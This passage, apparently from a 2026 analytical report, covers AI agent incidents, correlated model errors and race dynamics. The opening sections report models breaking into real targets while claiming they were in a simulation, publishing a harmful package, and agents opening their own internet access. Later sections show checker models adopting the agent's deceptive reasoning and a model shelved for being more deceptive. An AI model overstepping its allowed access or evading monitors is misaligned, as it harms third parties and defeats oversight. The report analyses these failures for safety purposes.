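The models responded to this in different ways. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise because it shared the fictional target's name. An internal research model tested whether the internet was real and wrongly decided that it was a complete replica. It stopped when it realized its mistake, but in most reruns it carried on. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation while publishing a harmful software package, which 15 outside systems installed. Anthropic has studied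 the fourth case, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, less than the others.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had written that their targets were simulated. In September, it revised its explanation to also blame the models for recklessness and biased reasoning, meaning that they interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue. It concluded that it should not have treated what Claude wrote as proof of what Claude believed.

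| Source of the problem | OpenAI's agents | Anthropic's models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Rewards for cheating and probing, persistence, a habit of contacting other agents | Biased reasoning and recklessness, with no single cause found in the training |
| Scaffold | Impossible tasks, very long runs, most product safeguards missing | Instructions that wrongly denied internet access and named no forbidden targets, no hacking safeguards |
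| Connection | A shared service with internet access, which the agents exploited | Internet access left open by mistake |

### Can the causes be separated?

Anthropic believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the tests had been offline. They also would not have happened if the models had stopped when they saw signs of a real target. Suppose 1% of tests are left online by mistake, and the model breaks into a real target in 80% of those, so that 0.8% of all tests end in a break-in. Fixing either the misconfiguration or the model's behavior would prevent all of these break-ins, so the harm cannot be divided into a share caused by each.

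Researchers can still change one cause at a time and measure how much the rate of harm changes. Both companies did some of this:

- **The model.** In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Their odds of doing harm were about nine times lower.
- **The scaffold.** OpenAI found that the tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym tests could fall more than 100-fold when a model ran with ChatGPT's usual scaffold and instructions.
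- **The evidence.** When Anthropic added clues that an attack was unauthorized, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Clearer signs that the internet was real barely changed what Mythos 5 did, and only unmistakable evidence made it stop.

The internet connection is harder to vary safely, but a separate incident allows a comparison. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions in a UK AI Security Institute test after the institute had deliberately given it internet access. So Mythos 5 could do harm through an intended connection as well as an accidental one.

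The 100-fold drop from the scaffold is larger than the ninefold drop from the newer models, but this doesn't show that scaffolds matter more. The companies used different models and tests, and OpenAI's figure is for how far the tendency can fall, not for a typical case. In Anthropic's reruns, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did harm only after correctly writing that their surroundings were simulated, so the reruns don't show how often they would do the same to a target they believed was real.

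The causes also affect each other. In Anthropic's tests, people left the connection open, but OpenAI's agents opened one for themselves. As models get better at opening connections, a list of an agent's permissions becomes a less reliable guide to what it can reach. Weak infrastructure can also affect what a model learns. OpenAI's research model was in training in May and June, while other agents were already using the shared service to exchange messages and get online. The model probably picked up a habit partly because of a weakness in the infrastructure at that time, and it still had the habit in July, after staff had rebuilt the service.

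Fixing the service would not have removed the habit, and retraining the model would have left the service open to the next one.

### Equal ability and equal mistakes

A model used to check another model can repeat its mistakes. METR had over a thousand very long records to read in six days, so it gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. METR found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, it did not make clear that an agent's action was plainly malicious and deceptive. Anthropic had a similar result when it tested a new monitor on the record of the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor missed the attack because it accepted Mythos 5's reasoning that the environment was simulated.

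Models converge in their errors when they increasingly fail on the same tasks or give the same wrong answers. This is different from converging in ability. Two models that each answer 90 of 100 questions correctly are equally able, whether or not they miss the same ten. If their misses don't overlap, at least one model is right each time, and a person who could always tell which answer was right would get all 100.

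*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both get a question wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, this happened 60% of the time. Random guessing among the three wrong options would produce a match a third of the time. In a set of 349 models, whose questions mostly had ten options, the models' wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing.

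Models from the same company agreed more often than others, and so did more accurate models. In the set of 71 models, two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average gave the same wrong answer about 74% of the time, according to the researchers' regression.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market with real résumés. Each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. If 20 firms chose at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some were presumably poor candidates whom human recruiters would also have rejected. But if one model misjudges an applicant, other models are likely to make the same mistake, even if every firm buys from a different company.

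Accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so a fair measure has to allow for that. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would have. For example, two independent models that are each right on 90% of four-option questions would agree about 81% of the time. If they actually agree 90% of the time, κ is about 0.46. Zero means that the models are no more alike than independent ones, and 1 means that they are identical. (The full measure also counts how much probability each model gives to every option.)

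Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. The more accurate the models were, the higher their κ. They also had nine models judge the written answers of 39 others without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after allowing for accuracy. One large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

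Faulty answer keys could explain part of the trend towards shared errors. Suppose the answer key is wrong on 30 of 1,000 questions, and every good model answers those questions correctly. They make up 10% of the apparent errors of a model that scores 70%, but 30% for a model that scores 90%. A larger proportion of the better models' errors would then seem to be shared, even though they answered those questions correctly. Tempting wrong options could have a similar effect, since people fall for them too.

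### Newer tests

Both studies used models that are now old and relied mostly on multiple-choice questions. Several studies from 2026 have looked at newer models and other kinds of task.

In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 were wrong on the same 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems. A statistical model based on how often pairs of models fail together predicted 2.3%, so pairwise comparisons understated how often the whole group would fail. The result rests on only 17 problems, so a few errors in the answer key would change it a lot. The rate was higher for programming tasks (7.9%) and for science questions without answer options (12.7%).

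Shared errors make it less useful to combine several models' answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the majority vote did not always match it. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

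The loss can be larger for numerical estimates. If N models make equally large errors, and the errors of each pair have a correlation of r, averaging the models is only as good as averaging N / (1 + (N − 1)r) independent ones. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.59 between different small models on rough estimation problems. At that correlation, averaging 30 models is only as good as averaging about 1.7 independent ones, and adding more barely helps. The paper also audited the answer key and found that suspect answers were not the main cause of the correlation.

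### What a second checker is worth

Shared errors matter most for safety when one model checks another's work, because people add a second checker to catch what the first one missed. Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of faults. If their misses are independent, they both miss 1%. If they miss exactly the same faults, they both miss 10%, and the second checker adds nothing. Between these extremes, with a miss rate of p and a correlation of r between the two checkers' misses, the share that both miss is p² + r × p(1 − p):

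| Correlation between misses | Faults both checkers miss | Share of the first checker's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 72% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

Chen's data on 15 models give a rough idea of how correlated real models' errors are. For models from different companies, the correlation was 0.38 on one set of questions and 0.46 on another. Two checkers with those correlations would both miss 4.4% and 5.1% of faults, respectively. For two checkers from the same company, the figures would be 4.6% and 5.8%. Choosing the second checker from another company would therefore help only slightly.

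However, Chen's models were answering questions, and checking someone else's work may be different. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) notes that Goel and colleagues did not test one model verifying another's output. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) comes closer to testing this. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro checked whether agents' work met a list of requirements, and on average their errors overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks.

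If that overlap is the number of shared errors divided by the number that either model made, two checkers that each miss 10% would both miss about 2.8% or 3.4%. That is roughly three times the 1% expected from independent checkers, but about a third of the 10% that one checker would miss alone. The estimate may be optimistic, because the errors include false alarms as well as misses. GPT-5.4 was especially strict on coding tasks, and a strict checker and a lenient one will make different errors.

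How a checker works may matter more than who made it. *Theoria* (2026) compared a method that checks an argument one step at a time with two that judge it as a whole. All three methods were wrong on only two of the 15 problems that at least one of them got wrong. By contrast, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which combining different models improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if their errors were independent. It warns that coming from different companies is weak evidence that models are independent, because developers train on much of the same public text and sometimes on each other's models. Distillation probably makes this worse, since a student model may learn its teacher's mistakes along with its correct answers.

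If a developer rewards a model whenever a checker approves its work, training favors the faults that checker misses, which makes checking harder than it would be if faults were random. In the extreme case, the first checker misses every remaining fault, so only the last column of the table applies. A second checker would catch 90% of those faults if its misses were independent of the first checker's, but only 45% if the correlation between their misses were 0.5.

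Developers therefore need some checks that don't depend on a language model's judgement, such as running the code, limiting network access and having people read a sample of the records. In July, ordinary security monitoring flagged the unusual activity that finally led OpenAI to its agents. Such monitoring had also produced an alert on 27 June, but people decided to let the test continue.

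## What a small lead means for company restraint and for law

Extra testing, monitoring and delays all use up time, and a developer with a small lead has little to spare. In August 2026, Anthropic's best released model was about two months ahead of OpenAI's, so Anthropic could have lost first place if it had delayed its release by much longer than that. Companies held back models and findings in 2026, but mostly for short periods or when caution also benefited their customers. A law can slow every developer at once, but current laws are better suited to large closed developers than to the open-weight developers close behind them.

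### A race in which safety costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled several teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the teams' "enmity". At e = 0 they don't care who wins, and at e = 1 they think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

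Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ, which is then also its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). It therefore has no reason to undercut the leader as long as

s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), or s ≤ Δ/e

So the leader can afford a safety level of Δ/e, or complete safety if its lead is at least as large as e. The risk of disaster is whatever remains:

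| Leader's advantage (Δ) | Risk at enmity 0.5 | Risk at enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% |
| 0.4 | 20% | 60% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 80% |
| 0.1 | 80% | 90% |

Competitors take more risk when they are closer in capability, and even more if they dread each other's success. Adding teams raises the risk further because it shrinks the expected gap between first and second place, which is µ/(n + 1) for n teams.

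Knowledge also adds risk. These figures come from the paper's formulas, with µ = 2 and e = 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

This is a problem for a field that publishes leaderboards, because labs can use them to see how small their leads are. But Armstrong and colleagues find that public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and capability matters little.

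The model has one race and one winner, whereas real labs lose first place and regain it, as Google did in the autumn. It also assumes that every safety measure slows a lab down. Some precautions do so only slightly. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing costs. If effective compute grows 14-fold a year, the rate used earlier for the leading labs, losing that much compute sets a lab back by about a month. Other precautions help to sell the product, because customers don't want an agent that deletes their files. The model fits best when a lab believes that one particular step, such as automating its own research, would give the winner a lasting advantage.

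### When each release seems to add little

A company under this pressure can argue that its model adds little danger if rivals offer similar ones. Safety frameworks use the term "marginal risk" for the risk a model adds to what other models already pose. The leading developers' frameworks now allow the companies to take it into account.

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The February 2026 rewrite dropped the promise to meet the full standard regardless of what rivals did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, explains that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic added that this had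 not yet happened.

The policy still contains promises to delay, but they depend on competitors. They apply to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that could replace its whole research staff at a competitive cost or that dramatically speed up AI progress:

- If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed to contain catastrophic risk, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
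- If all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, Anthropic will delay until it matches them.

Anthropic makes no promise to delay when a rival is close behind and at least one rival is careless, which is a fair description of a converged field. It says it would strongly consider pausing even in cases its promise to delay doesn't cover. If it relies on marginal risk to justify going ahead despite high industry-wide risk, it must publish its comparison with competitors and get approval from its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. These conditions make its reasoning visible, but they don't limit how much risk Anthropic can justify this way.

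The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from 2025, lets the company adjust its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a model with a similarly dangerous capability and weaker protection. OpenAI must acknowledge the change publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer". The last condition is weak when the other developer publishes weights, because almost any protection is better than safeguards that users can remove. OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026, so the clause may change.

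The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* similarly presented its measures as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that the company's adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

Total risk can rise even if each company applies such a clause correctly. Suppose two labs have equally dangerous models. If one lab releases its model, the chance of a serious attack in the next year rises by 10 percentage points, and if both do, it rises by 11. Each lab expects the other to release, so each calculates that its own release adds 1 point and decides the benefits are worth it. Their estimates add up to 2 points, although the two releases together raise the risk by 11. If each lab could count on the other to hold back, each would calculate a marginal risk of 10 points, and both might decide not to release. The problem repeats with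 every generation of models, because each release raises the baseline for the next comparison.

A lab is sometimes right to judge a release by its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond that of existing models. When a capability is already widespread, one more company offering it adds little risk, and a careful developer's release can even reduce accidents by drawing work away from less careful rivals. But to judge marginal risk, a lab has to know what its rivals have, including models they have not released.

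### What companies held back in 2026

In late September, OpenAI cancelled its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model did worse than its predecessor on tests of staying within the authorised task and of reporting what it had done. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) describes both tests.

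OpenAI's lead was small or nonexistent at the time, so the race model, read strictly, would have predicted a release. While OpenAI worked on a replacement, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on the Intelligence Index. But holding back did OpenAI limited harm, because it could keep selling GPT-6 Astra, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Paying customers would also have noticed the faults. The decision is good evidence that a lab will delay a release by a month or two to fix an agent's conduct, but weaker evidence that it would wait a year to prevent harm to people who aren't its customers.

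An earlier decision went further. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). Staff can still use a shelved model and train the next one, whereas a pause in training delays the company's most capable internal models. OpenAI later said that the pause hurt its competitive position, but outsiders can't measure by how much without knowing what the company would otherwise have trained.

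Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3, citing the model's hacking skills, which shows that restraint is not limited to closed or American developers. The delay may have been less of a sacrifice than it looks, because an open-weight developer can sell access through its own service before publishing the weights, without competition from other companies hosting the same model. Moonshot did this for about 12 days with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Since a short delay can bring in money as well as protect the public, it is realistic to ask the same of other open-weight developers.

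The December joint statement on cryptography was about findings rather than models. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had separately discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The two companies said they had told the US government, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models (Anthropic, 2026). They did not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers.

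The day before, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser had argued that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay within one country or a few AI labs. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, since adversaries could make the same discoveries anyway. The companies cited that argument in their statement. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but so far the facts support her point about containment, since two labs found weaknesses independently within months and a third could too.

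Secrecy is still useful if defenders move faster than the next discoverer. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. Most estimates put open-weight models two to ten months behind the frontier, and further behind in very hard mathematics than in other areas, so both companies have a reasonable chance of finishing in time. Organisations that keep to a schedule of several years probably won't. Outsiders can't calculate how much time is left because the companies withheld the date of the discovery.

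### Where rules can attach

Both companies say they want rules that would also bind their competitors. Anthropic's policy calls for third parties to judge the safety arguments of all relevant frontier developers. In November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared standards and limits on how far AI should exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that the proposal leaves open where the first limit lies and what evidence would be enough to pass it. OpenAI suggests pretraining loss as one measure of progress. Labs would have to test their models on the same text to use this measure, because their published curves are not comparable.

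A binding rule has to apply to something specific, such as large training runs, large developers, the release of weights or the organisations that use a model. Convergence affects each of these differently.

California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ poses systemic risk, which gives its developer extra duties. Such thresholds usually cover the first model with a new capability, because it tends to come from a very large training run, but they often miss later models that match it with less computation. By Epoch AI's estimate, DeepSeek trained R1, its answer to OpenAI's first reasoning model, with less than half the EU's threshold and a twenty-fifth of California's.

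As algorithms improve, a model of a given capability takes less compute to train and can fall below a legal compute threshold that once covered it. If each operation becomes 2.8 times as useful every year, the rate in the meek-models paper, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take 3.6 × 10²⁵ in a year and 1.3 × 10²⁵ in two. Lowering the threshold at the same rate would cover more and more developers, many of whom pose no new danger.

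A rule can also cover training without a fixed number. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This requirement would apply before a developer uses the model internally, and at the stage where some models learn to cheat. It would not affect capabilities that followers already have.

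The three American state laws focus on large developers. From January 2027, New York's law will require developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California already requires large developers to publish frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report incidents within 15 days. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028, which Morrison Foerster (2026) calls a first among the states.

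Rules for companies cover risks that rules for products miss, such as an internal model breaking out of its test environment. But revenue is a poor guide to the reach of an open-weight developer. Airbnb, for example, has relied on Alibaba's Qwen models without paying any Chinese developer for them. A small company could stay below a revenue threshold even if it published a model that millions of people use.

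The state laws require developers to publish frameworks, and GovAI notes that companies' existing frameworks served as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU. The requirements overlap enough that OpenAI (2026) published a single document in May explaining how it meets both California's law and the EU's code of practice. If a law mainly holds a company to its own framework, and that framework contains a marginal-risk clause, the company may be able to weaken its safeguards without breaking the law. Legislators could prevent this by setting minimum safeguards that do not depend on what competitors do.

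**Release of weights.** A ban or delay on publishing weights is the most direct way to keep a dangerous capability behind safeguards, but also the easiest for a single country to defeat. Özcan and colleagues observe that one company may consider a model too dangerous to publish while another publishes a comparable one with minimal evaluation. In early December 2026, an American ban would have removed Amazon's Ergo but left a stronger Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, available for download. Licence restrictions are no substitute for a ban, since Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that its models were used for Chinese military purposes.

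Existing rules treat open weights inconsistently:

- SB 53 has no exemption for open-weight models or foreign developers, but a state would struggle to enforce it against a company with no business there.
- The EU's Act covers foreign developers that offer models in the EU. It spares open-source models some paperwork, unless they pose systemic risk. The accompanying code of practice is voluntary and concentrates on safeguards before release, because developers can't monitor downloaded copies.
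- The White House's voluntary framework reviews certain closed models for hacking risk and reportedly leaves out open ones, according to The Next Web. It therefore examines the models that still have enforceable safeguards and skips those that don't.
- China's 2023 rules for generative AI cover both kinds of model but deal mainly with content, intellectual property and users' rights.

The Chinese rules may matter most here, because Chinese companies publish the strongest open-weight models. A shared rule that delays the release of weights until defenders have had time to prepare would need China's agreement. Z.ai's voluntary delay suggests that such a rule may be possible.

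Convergence weakens rules on deployers the least, because a hospital, for example, has to control what its agent can change whichever model it runs. These rules could also cover a fault that developers can't see. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training by fine-tuning it, and standard tests often missed the change. A company that customises an open-weight model should therefore have to test the customised version. The House committees' proposal to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure would also regulate deployers. The weakness of all these rules is that criminals will ignore them.

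Regulating a single activity or group is not enough. Rules on training and on large developers suit capabilities that few labs have and accidents that happen before release, while rules on deployers suit accidents after release. For deliberate misuse of a capability that has already spread, the law has little left to regulate except the targets.

### Building defences while the lead lasts

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a 2024 paper by Bernardi and colleagues, divides the protection of those targets into measures that avoid a harmful use, measures that defend against it, and measures that remedy the damage. For the cryptographic weaknesses, keeping the methods secret helps avoid attacks, moving to the new standards defends against them, and plans to replace compromised keys and restore systems are the remedy. Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle in which society assesses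 a risk, develops a response, carries it out and checks the result.

As models converge, better refusals at one developer achieve less, so the case for funding defenses such as software fixes gets stronger. A fix that cuts an attack's chance of success from 50% to 10% prevents four-fifths of the harm, whichever model the attacker uses. It also works against attackers who use no AI, so the money is not wasted if the forecasts are wrong. Open-weight models can help too. The Next Web reports that Cisco has released a family of them, Antares, that search code for vulnerabilities.

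For some harms, no realistic defence would come in time. If the new weaknesses affect encryption, an eavesdropper who recorded messages years ago could read them later, even if standards change now. An engineered disease can spread faster than anyone can make a vaccine. Remedies are useless against an AI system that its developers can't regain control of. For these harms, prevention has to come first, which means restraint in training and release.

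Even defences that work can leave defenders constantly exposed if new capabilities arrive quickly enough. Suppose each new hacking ability reaches open-weight models six months after the first closed model has it, and the matching defence is fully installed ten months after that first model has it. Attackers then have four months in which the ability is freely available and the defence is incomplete. If a new ability appears every four months, these periods join up and defenders are always exposed. If developers delayed the release of weights by two months, each period would shrink to two months, and defenders would be exposed half the time. Installing defences two months faster would have the same effect, and doing both would eliminate the exposed periods.
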